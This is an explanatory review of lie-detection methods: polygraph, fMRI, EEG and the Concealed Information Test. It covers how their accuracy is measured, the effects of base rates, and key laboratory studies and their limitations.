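# Brain-imaging lie detection compared with polygraph and behavioral methods, in courts, in security screening and in AI systems

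## What a lie detector claims to measure, and how its accuracy is stated

Lie detection is the attempt to tell, from signs an observer can record, whether a person is lying or hiding knowledge. The best-known instrument, the polygraph, measures sweating, breathing, pulse and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. Most people, including police officers and judges, rely on how a speaker looks and sounds and whether the story is coherent. Neuroscientists have tried to detect lies from brain activity, chiefly with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which infers that activity from changes in blood oxygen, and electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp. AI researchers have begun training lie detectors on the numbers a language model computes internally instead of on its output text.

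Advocates of these methods often quote their accuracy as a single percentage, which means little unless the reader knows what the researchers counted as a lie and how they counted.

### What counts as a lie

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes to another person, intending that person to believe it. This is the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), though philosophers dispute nearly every part of it.

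The traditional definition of lying does not require the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta where his comrade is hiding. Ibbieta says the cemetery, believing this is untrue, but the comrade happens to be there and the guards arrest him. By this definition Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true. It is far more common for someone to repeat a falsehood in good faith, which is not lying.

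A lie detector is meant to detect a mismatch between what a person says and what that person believes. Checking the facts cannot establish such a mismatch. A witness who remembers a blue car as red has a false memory but believes what she says, so a flawless lie detector would clear her. The same is true of patients who confabulate, filling gaps in memory with invented events that they believe are real.

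People can also mislead without lying. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Mary intends to deceive John, but because her statement is true, she does not lie under the traditional definition. Neither does a person who only leaves something out. Some researchers define lying more broadly. Aldert Vrij, a psychologist who studies deception, counts any deliberate attempt to create, without warning, a belief that one considers untrue, which includes Mary's answer.

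In a typical laboratory study, researchers tell participants to answer some questions truthfully and others falsely, so the study gives no direct information about answers like Mary's. It is even debatable whether the participants are lying, since the experimenter ordered the false answers and nobody need be deceived. Philosophers who think lying requires no intention to deceive would say that they are, and would say the same of a frightened witness who gives false testimony without caring whether anyone believes it.

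In the Concealed Information Test, an examiner presents a true detail of the crime among equally plausible alternatives and looks for a different reaction to the true one. *Deception research today* points out that this test is meant to detect whether the suspect knows something that an innocent person would not, rather than deception as such.

### From the lie to the score

Every method of detecting lies depends on the same chain of causes. Lying sets off a process inside the person, the process produces a signal that can be recorded, and a person or computer program classifies the signal as deceptive or truthful. For the polygraph, according to the National Research Council's committee review *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), lying leads to psychological arousal, arousal changes skin conductance, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and a scoring procedure turns those changes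 into a verdict. For brain scanning, according to Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen's *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (2013), the process is mental effort, because a liar has to hold back the truth and come up with a believable substitute. This effort changes blood oxygen a second or two after neurons become active, and researchers look for the change by comparing scans made during lies with scans made during truthful answers.

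Lie detection can use four kinds of signal. Brain measurements record activity in the brain as it produces the lie. Autonomic measurements, which the polygraph takes, record bodily reactions that are largely involuntary, such as sweating and pulse. Demeanor is what a listener can see and hear, such as the pitch of the voice or the length of an answer. The content of speech is what remains in a transcript, such as how detailed the account is, whether it is consistent, and whether it fits known facts.

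A polygraph examiner sits in the room with the examinee and may be swayed by a nervous manner while believing that the verdict came from the charts. To find out what the instrument contributes, the National Research Council recommends looking at verdicts from computer programs or from trained examiners who have seen only the charts.

The EEG study *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding* describes the whole field as tracking by-products of deception, and none of the four records the lie itself. A test can therefore fail even with perfect instruments, because the by-product may not reliably accompany lying. For the polygraph, the National Research Council found no scientific evidence that deception has the same psychological significance for everyone, and it notes that arousal accompanies many states besides lying. For example, a truthful person may be aroused by fear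 of a false accusation.

### Counting right and wrong verdicts

To score a detector, researchers need ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied. In a laboratory they have it because they assigned the lies. Outside the laboratory, it can be hard even to define what the truth would be. The US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, told the council that 85 of the first 2,000 people in its polygraph security screening program showed a "significant response". All 85 eventually admitted to some minor breach, such as pillow talk. If the purpose was to find serious breaches, as agency officials said, these were 85 false alarms, assuming nobody was hiding anything worse. The polygraph examiners seemed to regard them as successes. The council had also heard repeatedly that almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some minor infraction.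 If so, a hard interview with the people who passed might have produced plenty of admissions too.

Once the truth is known, two proportions describe a detector's verdicts:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of liars whom the test flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of truthful people whom the test clears. The **false positive rate**, the share of truthful people whom it flags, is one minus the specificity.

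Most tests yield a score, and someone has to choose the cutoff above which a score means "deceptive". The shares of liars and truthful people that a test classifies correctly both depend on that cutoff. The council works through a hypothetical test of middling quality. With a lenient cutoff, it flags 50% of liars and 12% of truthful people. With a strict cutoff, it flags 88% of liars and 50% of truthful people. With a cutoff in between, it classifies 72.5% of each group correctly. The council calls the choice of cutoff a matter of policy, and found little awareness of it among the government agencies that use polygraphs.

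Examiners reading the same charts can differ in how readily they judge someone guilty. In a 1981 experiment, Szucko and Kleinmuntz gave six experienced interpreters the charts of 30 people, half of them guilty of a mock crime, and asked them to rate their confidence in each person's guilt on an eight-step scale. If all six had used the same step as their cutoff, the most cautious interpreter would have wrongly flagged 27% of the innocent people and the least cautious 76%.

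Researchers who want one number that does not depend on the cutoff use the **AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate for every possible cutoff. In lie detection, the AUC is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen truth, with a tie counted as one half. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector 100%. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) illustrates the calculation with medical imaging. In its example, one reader rated 109 brain scans, 51 abnormal and 58 normal, from 1 to 5, with higher ratings for more suspicious scans. Pairing every abnormal scan with every normal one makes 2,958 pairs. Each pair scores 1 if the abnormal scan has the higher rating, one half for a tie and 0 otherwise. The AUC is the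 average score, 0.893.

The AUC helps compare detectors, but it is a poor way to judge a verdict. It measures how often a detector scores a randomly chosen liar above a randomly chosen truth-teller, and no examiner is given a pair known to contain one of each.

Press coverage and sales material tend to favor "percent correct", which is the worst of these measures. Examiners can raise it by calling hard cases inconclusive and leaving them out. In nine sets of results from US Department of Defense screening studies, the share of cases without a verdict ranged from zero to half. Percent correct also depends on what share of the people tested are guilty. The council considered a hypothetical test with an AUC of 0.90 and a strict cutoff. If half the people tested are guilty, the test is right 60% of the time. If one in a thousand is a spy, it is right 99.5% of the time with the same cutoff, even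 though it misses eight spies out of ten.

### Why the base rate decides what a flag is worth

A judge or a security officer rarely needs to know what share of liars a test catches. The question is whether this person, whom the test has flagged, is lying. The answer depends on the **base rate**, the share of liars among the people tested:

share of flagged people who are lying = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

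The top line counts the liars whom the test flags. The bottom line adds the truthful people whom it flags by mistake. Take a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, better than most of what the lie detection literature can offer under realistic conditions, and give it to 10,000 people:

| Liars among 10,000 people | Liars flagged | Truthful people flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
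| 5,000 (1 in 2) | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 1,000 (1 in 10) | 900 | 900 | 50% |
| 100 (1 in 100) | 90 | 990 | 8.3% |

The test is the same in every row. When half the people lie, nine flags in ten are right. When one in a hundred lies, the test flags 90 liars but also wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 truthful people, or 990, so eleven of every twelve flags are wrong. For half of the flags to be right at that base rate, the specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1%.

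In the last row, passing the test also provides little information. Of the 8,920 people it clears, 10 are lying, or about one in 900, but 99% of the people tested were truthful to begin with.

### Two kinds of validity

All these numbers come from particular people in a particular setting. Whether they apply elsewhere depends partly on **construct validity**, which is whether the test measures what it is said to measure. A bathroom scale, for example, measures weight. It gives a tolerable estimate of body fat for most people but badly misjudges a weightlifter, and a more precise scale would not help.

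A lie detector that does well in trials may still fail when someone uses a countermeasure, which is anything a tested person does on purpose to defeat the test. The National Research Council compares the polygraph with airport X-ray machines. Trials can show that screeners find weapons in bags. People who also understand how materials register in an X-ray image can predict what will happen with a weapon disguised in a way nobody has tried. Without that kind of understanding, a good trial result may show only that nobody used a countermeasure. The council allows that a test could be accurate enough to be useful in some settings even if the theory behind it remains weak.

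**External validity** is whether a result holds for people, settings and stakes other than those studied. A carmaker's fuel figure may be correct for the test track, but a driver in winter city traffic will burn more. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen argue that it is hard for brain-scanning studies to isolate the effect of lying and also have external validity. To isolate the effect, scientists make the lying and truthful conditions as alike as possible, which makes the task artificial. Almost any step toward a real interrogation brings back the differences they removed.

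US federal judges use the Daubert standard to decide whether scientific testimony is reliable enough to admit. Under that standard, a lie detector's high accuracy in the laboratory is not sufficient by itself.

### The case for getting closer to the mechanism

Much of the enthusiasm for newer methods rests on the claim that a reading taken nearer to the mechanism of lying is better evidence than behavior. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Using Imaging to Identify Deceit* distinguishes methods that look for involuntary bodily reactions, such as the polygraph and the reading of fleeting facial expressions, from direct measures of the brain. Sweat and facial expression are several steps removed from the decision to lie. Heat, illness, temperament and practice can interfere at each step, so an instrument that skips those steps ought to be less affected by them.

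A little arithmetic shows how far the argument reaches. Suppose that lying affects the instrument only by way of one inner process, say mental effort. Let s be the share of liars who make the effort and t the share of truthful people who make it too. Let a be the chance that the instrument registers the effort when it is there, and b the chance that it registers effort when there is none. Then

sensitivity − false positive rate = (s − t) × (a − b)

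Measuring closer to the mechanism can detect the mental effort of lying more accurately, but it doesn't change how often liars and truthful people make that effort. Suppose 90% of liars make it, and so do 30% of truthful people, who may be choosing their words with care. An instrument that detects the effort in 80% of the people who make it, and wrongly reports it in 20% of those who don't, flags 74% of liars and 38% of truthful people. A perfect instrument improves those figures to 90% and 30%. A better scanner cannot reduce the remaining 30%, because those truthful people are making the effort it measures.

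Whether brain measurements have a better first bracket than the polygraph is a separate empirical question, and being close to the brain does not settle it. Meijer, Verschuere and colleagues, in *Deception detection with behavioral, autonomic, and neural measures*, find that brain-imaging studies of deception lack conceptual clarity and have many methodological problems that are not unique to imaging.

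## The case for reading lies from brain scans

Advocates of brain scanning start from the theory that lying takes mental effort, because the true answer comes to mind first and the liar has to hold it back. According to *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection*, a 2024 review, several lie detection techniques share this assumption. Psychologists call it the cognitive view of deception. The simplest evidence for it, which Suchotzki (2015) cites, is that people typically take longer to lie than to tell the truth.

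Hakun, Ruparel and colleagues (2008), in *Towards clinical trials of lie detection with fMRI*, describe lying as a task that relies heavily on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it, and on the brain systems that control behavior and attention. Neuroscientists associate these functions with the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, and with parts of the parietal cortex, nearer the crown of the head. If this account is right, those regions are more active during a lie than during a truthful answer, and fMRI can record the difference.

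Most fMRI studies of deception find extra activity in frontal and parietal regions. Langleben (2016), a psychiatrist at the University of Pennsylvania and a leading advocate of the method, lists the inferior and superior frontal cortex, the inferior parietal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of each hemisphere. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions*, which pools many such studies, finds mainly the same frontal and parietal areas. The subject of the lie seems to make little difference to activity in these areas. In *Neural correlates of deception*, people lied about their own past and about their beliefs, and frontal and parietal regions became more active in both cases. Activity in some other regions, including the right amygdala, depended on what the lie was about.

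*Using fMRI to decode true thoughts independent of intention to conceal* bears directly on whether people form the true answer before they lie. Researchers trained a computer program to tell whether the true answer to a question was yes or no, using scans of people answering honestly. When they ran it on scans from trials in which people were told to deceive, it still recovered the true answer, with median accuracies of 66%, 75% and 78.5% in three brain regions, compared with 50% for guessing. So some trace of the honest answer is present while the person gives the opposite one. The experiment does not show how much effort it takes to suppress that answer, and most fMRI lie tests depend on that effort.

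Langleben prefers the scanner to the polygraph because it records activity "at the source of target behavior", rather than after the nerves have carried a signal to the skin and heart. The scanner also locates activity to within millimeters, and fear has its own well-defined pattern in the brain, so Langleben suggests that a scanner may be better at telling a frightened truthful person from a liar. If he is right, fewer truthful people would show the process that the test looks for, which a more precise polygraph could not achieve.

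By 2008, when the review *Functional MRI Lie Detection* appeared, two start-ups were proposing to sell brain-scan lie tests. *Integrating Brain Science and Law* names them as Cephos and No Lie MRI. Steven Laken of Cephos, based in Pepperell, Massachusetts, co-authored one of the founding experiments. A US federal court later refused to admit a Cephos scan in the Semrau case. No Lie MRI was based in Tarzana, California. In The Scientist's *Watching the Brain Lie*, the writer describes the company's demonstration video, which featured a dispute over gin rummy, and doubts that anyone would spend $10,000 to win that argument.

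### One man's résumé

Hakun and Langleben's team published a test of one person in enough detail for readers to follow it from the lie to the verdict. The volunteer was a 53-year-old reporter who was writing about the method for the *Washington Post* and wanted to try it on himself.

Langleben played a recruiter and told the reporter that a job as a science writer required military service, a college degree and two published books, and that he should use "whatever means necessary" to get hired. The reporter returned an embellished résumé with supporting documents. Langleben chose three claims that were probably false: a book the reporter had not written, a degree from Notre Dame, and service in the Marine Corps. He added three that anyone could verify: a book the reporter had written, his job at the *Post*, and his house.

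In the scanner, the reporter saw each question with a picture, such as the altered diploma, and pressed a button for yes or no. The six questions each appeared 15 times in shuffled order, for a total of 90 presentations in nine minutes. He answered yes to all six by design, because switching between yes and no can itself activate the prefrontal and parietal regions that the test relies on.

Meanwhile the scanner recorded the whole brain every three seconds, in small cubes called voxels, about three millimeters on a side. A program then modeled the signal in each voxel as a sum:

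signal(t) = β₁x₁(t) + β₂x₂(t) + … + noise

Here x₁(t) is the rise and fall in blood oxygen that the first type of question should cause, given the moments when it appeared on the screen, and β₁ is how strongly this voxel responded to it. The three true claims shared one term, and each doubtful claim had its own. The team then subtracted the response to the true claims from the response to each doubtful one:

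contrast = β(doubtful claim) − β(true claims)

The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever the two conditions share, such as reading the question and pressing the button. What remains should reflect lying, along with anything else that differed between the conditions.

Dividing the contrast by its statistical uncertainty gives each voxel a score. Researchers color the voxels that score above a cutoff, which produces the familiar picture of a brain with bright patches. Even when there is no real effect, one voxel in twenty passes the usual 5% cutoff by chance. Hakun and colleagues therefore counted a patch as significant only if at least 83 adjoining voxels passed.

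Lie-minus-truth maps are hard to use for judging one person because they usually come from averaging many people, and an average can show a clear effect that is absent in some of them. According to *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, fMRI studies with similar procedures have also failed to replicate one another fully, although most of them implicate the prefrontal cortex. *Historical Techniques of Lie Detection* cites a study in which no single region identified lies accurately in individuals. The best region, the medial prefrontal cortex, worked for 71% of the participants.

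To deal with this, researchers check whether the new person's map resembles a pattern found in earlier participants. Three team members who did not know which of the reporter's claims were false inspected the maps and reached a joint opinion. The maps for the claims about the book and the degree showed the expected prefrontal and parietal activity. But the map for the claim about military service showed some activity in the left parietal cortex, none in the prefrontal cortex, and a response in the amygdala and hippocampus, which are involved in emotion and memory.

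The reporter had lied about all three, so an examiner who followed the pattern would have missed one lie. Hakun and colleagues conclude that the theory needs to include emotion as well as mental effort. That may be right, but it makes a verdict harder to reach, because a truthful answer could then be mistaken for a lie if it involved either prefrontal effort or an emotional response.

### The ring and the watch

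A single case cannot give an accuracy rate. The early group experiments used artificial lies. Farah (2014) recounts that people in the scanner looked at playing cards, or picked a number and denied having picked it. Kozel, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, used a small theft instead and were the first to report using fMRI to judge whether individuals were lying. The team included Andrew Kozel and Mark George of the Medical University of South Carolina, and Laken of Cephos.

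Each participant "stole" either a ring or a watch and then denied taking either one, so one denial was true and the other false. The two questions were nearly identical. According to Scientific American's *Building a Portrait of a Lie in the Brain*, the researchers mixed in neutral questions and questions about minor wrongdoing, which participants were supposed to answer truthfully.

The team developed its analysis method on 30 people and then tested it on 31 others. Testing on new people matters because a scan contains so many voxels that researchers can almost always find some that happen to separate lies from truths in the people they have already studied. The team correctly identified the stolen object for 93% of the first group and for 28 of the 31 new people (90%). The researchers later repeated the experiment with a different scanner at another site and identified the right object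 for 25 of 29 people.

The task was easier than it sounds, though, because the researchers knew that everyone had taken one of two objects and only had to decide which of two denials looked more like a lie. Guessing would have been right half the time. An examiner with one suspect and one accusation has no such pair to compare. If the scores for true and false denials follow bell curves of equal width, a detector that picks the lie from a pair 90% of the time would classify a single denial correctly about 82% of the time. The experiment also had no innocent participants, so it could not show how often the method wrongly flags someone who took nothing.

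### Adding people who had done nothing

In 2009 the South Carolina researchers and their colleagues published a test that did include innocent people. They randomly assigned adults to two groups. One group damaged and stole compact discs that held incriminating video footage, and also picked up an envelope from a researcher. The other group did neither. In the scanner, everyone claimed to have picked up the envelope and not to have touched the discs, so the saboteurs were lying about the discs and the innocent group was lying about the envelope.

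The team also gave each person the ring-or-watch test, to check that the scanner could detect that person's lies. The test identified the right object for only 25 of 36 people (69%), well below the earlier results. Among the people who passed this check, the computer scoring produced a sabotage verdict for 24. It correctly identified all nine saboteurs but cleared only five of the 15 innocent people.

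Sensitivity was 100% and specificity 33%. The test flagged 19 people, ten of whom had done nothing to the discs, and cleared five, all of them innocent. The researchers concluded that it could help to rule a suspect out but not to rule one in.

Ruling people out is the more promising use, but it requires a test that almost never misses a guilty person, and nine saboteurs are too few to show that this test meets that standard. A test that catches only two guilty people in three would still catch all nine about once in forty attempts. The preliminary check also limits this use, because it left 11 of the 36 participants without a usable result.

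### Letting a program learn the pattern

Hakun's team judged the reporter's maps by eye. A pattern classifier is a program that instead analyzes many voxels at once. It multiplies the activity in each voxel by a weight, adds up the results, and classifies the answer as a lie if the total exceeds a cutoff. The program learns the weights from scans already labeled as lies or truths. It can therefore use a faint difference spread over much of the brain, even when no single region shows it clearly. Langleben cites laboratory studies in which such programs exceeded 90% accuracy.

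Advocates also favor automatic scoring because a human examiner no longer decides whether someone is lying. Rusconi and Mitchener-Nissen object that the people who design the analysis also make subjective choices, and they want the algorithms open to scrutiny.

Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, trained a classifier on lies that people chose to tell. They scanned 33 people playing a game for money. In each of 40 rounds, the player saw two ways of dividing a payment with a partner, for example $10 for the player and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The partner had to choose one without seeing the amounts, relying on a message from the player such as "Option A will earn you more money than B." A player who wanted the larger sum had to send a false message. Nobody told the players to lie, and about 55% of their messages were false.

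For each player, the researchers averaged the scans from the lying rounds into one image and those from the truthful rounds into another. They trained the classifier on 32 players, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until they had tested it on every player. The classifier told the two images apart 78.8% of the time.

On single rounds, the classifier's AUC was only 56.6%, because the signal from one answer is weak and noisy. Averaging about 20 answers of the same kind brings the signal out, but Lee and colleagues could sort the rounds into lies and truths before averaging because they already knew which was which. An examiner does not know which answers are lies and can only repeat the same question many times, as the reporter's examiners did, and hope that the 15th lie engages the brain in the same way as the first. The classifier also did nearly as well at predicting selfish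 choices in a companion game that involved no lying, so at least part of what it had learned was not specific to deception.

### The scanner against the polygraph

If measuring closer to the brain gives better evidence, a scanner should detect the same lie in the same people more accurately than a polygraph. Langleben and six colleagues tested this in an experiment they ran mostly in 2008 and 2009 and published in 2016. The US Army Research Office, the University of Pennsylvania's imaging center and No Lie MRI paid for it. The researchers stated that the funders played no role in conducting or publishing the study.

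Twenty-eight healthy people, 24 years old on average, each wrote down a number from 3 to 8 and kept the note in a pocket. Each then had a polygraph session and an fMRI session two hours apart, some starting with the polygraph and others with the scan. In both sessions they answered questions about every number from 1 to 9 and denied having written any of them. Their denials about 1, 2 and 9 were known to be true, since nobody could have chosen those numbers.

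Three professional polygraph examiners, each with at least 20 years of experience, read the charts and named the number that each person was most likely hiding. One of them had also conducted the polygraph sessions. Three neuroscientists who had never worked on deception read the scans after 15 minutes of training, which included a picture of the typical lie-minus-truth pattern from earlier studies. None of the six knew the hidden numbers, and they worked independently. A rater guessing at random would be right one time in six.

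| Result | fMRI | Polygraph |
|---|---|---|
| At least two of three raters named the hidden number | 24 of 28 (85.7%) | 20 of 28 (71.4%) |
| All three raters named it | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 17 of 28 (60.7%) |
| Average success of a single rater | 87% | 70% |

The neuroscientists also agreed with one another more often than the polygraph examiners did. The best part of the proponents' case is that neuroscientists with 15 minutes of training read the scans more accurately than experienced examiners read the polygraph charts.

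Langleben's team reports that an fMRI rater was 24% more likely than a polygraph rater to find the number, and that chance would produce such a gap less than one time in a thousand. (The paper prints a 95% confidence interval of 2.3 to 3.5 for this ratio of 1.24, which must be an error, since the interval excludes the ratio.) The calculation uses each rater's verdict separately, but three people looking at the same scan are not three independent tests, and they nearly always agreed.

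Counting people instead of raters gives a weaker result. In the paper's list of verdicts, there were seven people for whom the majority of fMRI raters succeeded and the majority of polygraph raters failed, and three for whom the reverse happened. Both methods succeeded for 17 others and failed for one. If the two methods were equally good, a split of seven to three or wider would occur by chance about one time in three. fMRI may well be better, but 28 people are too few to show it.

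Langleben concedes another reason the comparison could have favored the scanner. A polygraph records bodily arousal, and a person who risks nothing by being caught has little reason to become aroused. The test was a stimulation test, which examiners use before a real examination to show that the instrument responds when the person lies. These data don't show how the two methods would compare with a suspect who has something to lose.

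The study's largest limitation, which the team acknowledges, is that every participant was hiding a number. The raters always knew there was a lie to find, so the experiment did not measure how often either method would accuse an innocent person. The paper lists a specificity of 97% or 98% for each fMRI rater, but this is the share of unhidden numbers that the rater correctly did not pick, not the share of truthful people cleared. Each of the 28 participants had five unhidden numbers, 140 in all, and raters picked one number per person. A rater with four wrong picks therefore scores 136 out of 140, or 97%, while someone picking at random would score 83%.

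The same problem affects the study's most striking result. For 17 people, the majority of fMRI raters and the majority of polygraph raters chose the same number, and they were right every time. Langleben's team suggests that combining the two methods might one day make false accusations rare enough for criminal cases. But two methods that each have to choose one number out of six will seldom make the same mistake. A real suspect may be hiding nothing, and then the examiners can both be wrong just by calling the suspect a liar.

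Langleben's team asks for larger trials with truthful participants and realistic stakes. Langleben and Moriarty (2012) had already called for publicly funded clinical trials at several research centers, like those regulators expect for a medical device.

### Catching the preparation

If lying takes effort, some of that effort should begin before the lie. In *Neural correlates of deception*, preparing to lie activated frontal and parietal regions distinct from those active during the lie itself. fMRI is slow for studying the seconds before an answer because changes in blood oxygen lag behind brain activity, whereas EEG has almost no lag.

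*Brain signals can reveal when a person is preparing to tell a lie* (Setionago, 2026) describes an EEG study by Emely Voltz of the University of Bonn and her colleagues, published in *NeuroImage* in 2026. Thirty-two people answered questions about themselves. Each had to lie about one category, such as origin or address, and tell the truth about the rest. A cue word announced the category two and a half seconds before each question, which gave the person time to prepare.

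Cues that announced a lie produced stronger signals of attention and anticipation than cues that announced a truthful answer. Alpha power, the strength of a brain rhythm that tends to be strong when the brain is idle, fell. Both changes came before the lie itself and fit the theory that the brain gathers resources for a demanding task. Using the three most informative measures together, the researchers correctly identified which category each person was lying about in 24 of 32 cases. One verdict was wrong and seven were inconclusive. Accuracy was therefore 96% excluding the inconclusive cases, or 75% counting them as failures.

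Voltz's participants lied on instruction, and the cue signaled in advance when they would have to lie. Each also had one category to lie about, so the researchers, like Langleben's raters, were looking for a lie they knew was there.

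## The case for testing what a person recognizes instead of whether they lie

Langleben and Voltz both looked for signs of lying in the brain. Some psychologists think this is the wrong thing to look for, because no response occurs only when people lie. Gershon Ben-Shakhar of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, who wrote *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test*, calls the lack of such a response the major obstacle to detecting deception directly.

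Two papers by the psychologist David Lykken, in 1959 and 1960, drew attention to the Concealed Information Test, which checks for knowledge of the crime instead of lies.

### Five weapons and six questions

If a killer used a knife and the police have kept this secret, an examiner could present the suspect with the five weapons listed in *Belief or disbelief in feedback influences the detection efficiency*: a knife, a gun, a brick, an ice pick and a rope. The examiner presents them one at a time and records the suspect's reaction to each, traditionally how much the skin sweats. To an innocent person the knife is one weapon among five, but the killer knows it is the right one and tends to react to it more strongly.

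The usual explanation is the orienting response, an involuntary shift of attention toward something new or personally significant. Sweating increases, the heart slows, breathing becomes shallower and the pupils widen. The reaction to a crime item fades with repetition and grows when the item appears less often, as an orienting response should. *Neural Signals Associated with Orienting Response and Arousal Inhibition* describes another theory, that part of the reaction comes from people trying to suppress their arousal. Ben-Shakhar reports that the test works better when participants have a reason to avoid detection, which would fit this theory.

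An innocent person will still react most strongly to one of the five weapons, and one time in five it will be the knife. A single question therefore proves little. But an examiner who has six secret details can ask six questions with five alternatives each. The chance that an innocent person reacts most strongly to the crime item every time is

(1/5)⁶ = 1/15,625, or about 0.006%

Culprits will seldom get a perfect score either. Suppose that a culprit reacts most strongly to the crime item on 80% of the questions. The examiner then has to choose how many such reactions to require:

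| Strongest reactions to the crime item, out of six | Innocent people flagged | Culprits flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 0.006% | 26% |
| At least five | 0.16% | 66% |
| At least four | 1.7% | 90% |
| At least three | 9.9% | 98% |

The last column depends on my made-up 80%, but the column for innocent people depends only on the number of questions and alternatives. An examiner can therefore work out the false positive rate before the test begins. Nobody can do this for a brain scan used to detect mental effort, because nobody knows in advance how many truthful people will make that effort.

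In Lykken's first experiment, some people committed one or two mock crimes and others committed none. Using skin conductance alone, he caught 88% of the guilty and flagged none of the innocent. In his second experiment, he tested 20 people on 25 details of their own lives and correctly identified all 20.

### Details that stay secret and stay in memory

The calculation fails if the crime item stands out to an innocent person. Rissman and Murphy (2024), in *Brain-Based Memory Detection and the New Science of Mind Reading*, imagine a victim killed with a baseball bat. If the alternatives are a tire iron, a metal candlestick and a brick, the bat is the only wooden object and the only piece of sports equipment, and it may mean something to a suspect who played baseball as a child. The alternatives can also cause problems. If the test uses a watch as an alternative to a stolen ring, a burglar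 who took the ring and also stole a watch from another house may react to both.

A more serious problem is that the details may have leaked through the press or during earlier interrogations. In an experiment that Rissman and Murphy describe, some participants were told to steal a ring but did not. The test could hardly distinguish them from those who had taken it.

Some researchers have tried asking "Did you kill him with a knife?" instead of asking whether a knife was the weapon, so that an innocent person who has heard about the knife can truthfully say no. In one comparison, this lowered the false positive rate among such people, but only to 50%, and a later experiment found no benefit. Examiners can also go through the items with the suspect beforehand and drop any the suspect has an innocent reason to know. Ben-Shakhar advises against using the test at all once the crime items have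 leaked.

The test also works only if the culprit noticed the details and still remembers them. A burglar who sweeps jewelry into a bag in the dark may not recognize any of it later. When researchers tested participants a week or two after a mock crime, the participants had forgotten some peripheral details, such as a picture on the wall, and did not react to them. They still reacted to central details, such as the type of weapon.

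It is hard for the examiner to choose which facts to test, because the ones a culprit remembers best are also the ones that detectives and reporters are most likely to mention. The type of signal may matter here. In *P300 amplitudes in the concealed information test*, Gamer and Berti (2012) tested 20 people a week after a mock crime and found that how deeply a person had processed a detail affected skin conductance more than it affected the P300, a brain response.

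It can also be hard to find enough details to ask about. Ben-Shakhar recommends at least five questions, and cites an estimate that examiners could have asked four or more in only about 13% of the FBI cases that involved a polygraph. But he doubts this explains why Western police rarely use the test. Japanese police were giving about 5,000 of these tests a year when he wrote in 2012, typically with five questions, each repeated five times. He puts more weight on the training and habits of Western polygraph examiners.

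### Recognition in brain waves

The P300 is a rise in voltage over the parietal cortex that begins about 300 milliseconds after a person sees or hears something rare and meaningful. Researchers have used it to look for concealed knowledge since the late 1980s. Other electrical activity in the brain obscures any single P300, so researchers present each item many times and average the recordings.

The original design uses three kinds of stimuli. *Financial Incentive Does Not Affect P300 in the Complex Trial Protocol* gives typical proportions for a test in which the crime item is a stolen diamond necklace. The necklace makes up 15% of the presentations, and comparable valuables such as a watch or a bracelet make up 70%. The remaining 15% are targets, for which the person has to press a different button. Targets keep the person paying attention and should produce a P300 in everyone, so if the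 targets produce none, the recording is unusable. The necklace should produce a P300 only in someone who knows about the theft.

J. Peter Rosenfeld of Northwestern University and his colleagues saw that, in this design, deciding whether each item is a target takes attention away from recognizing the necklace, which makes the P300 smaller. People had also learned to beat the test by making secret responses to the irrelevant items. In 2008 the team introduced the Complex Trial Protocol, which separates recognizing an item from deciding whether something is a target. The person first sees a crime item or an irrelevant item and presses a key just to acknowledge seeing it. A second or two later a string of digits appears, and the person presses one key for 11111 and another for any other string.

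*The first independent study on the Complex Trial Protocol* (Lukács, Weiss and colleagues, 2016) shows how this leads to a verdict on one person. Participants saw seven surnames, each 50 times in shuffled order. For the "guilty" participants, one of these was their own, which they were trying to hide. Their average P300 was usually larger for that name than for the other names. Noise alone will make any two averages differ, so the researchers used the bootstrap, a statistical method, to check how reliable the difference was.

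Suppose 40 recordings of the brain's response to the person's own name are free of blinks and other interference. A program picks one at random, puts it back, picks again, and continues until it has 40, so some recordings appear more than once and others not at all. It averages these and measures the height of the P300. Then it does the same with 40 recordings drawn from the irrelevant names and notes which P300 is larger. It repeats this 1,000 times. If the P300 for the person's own name is larger more than 900 times, the test result is that the person recognizes the name.

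All the names are alike to an innocent person, so the count can fall almost anywhere. Among the 14 innocent participants, it ranged from 244 to 964. A cutoff of 900 wrongly flagged one of them, and a cutoff of 700 would have flagged five.

### How accurate the tests are in the laboratory

In a meta-analysis that Ben-Shakhar summarizes, the P300 separated people with guilty knowledge from people without it better than any bodily measure. The gap between the two groups' average scores was 2.55 standard deviations for the P300, 1.73 for skin conductance and 0.88 for heart rate. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the gaps correspond to AUCs of about 96%, 89% and 73%. This is some of the better evidence that measuring closer to the brain helps, because all the measures were used in the same kind of test. However, 80% of the P300 studies came from Rosenfeld's laboratory, and combining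 several bodily measures works better than using the best one alone.

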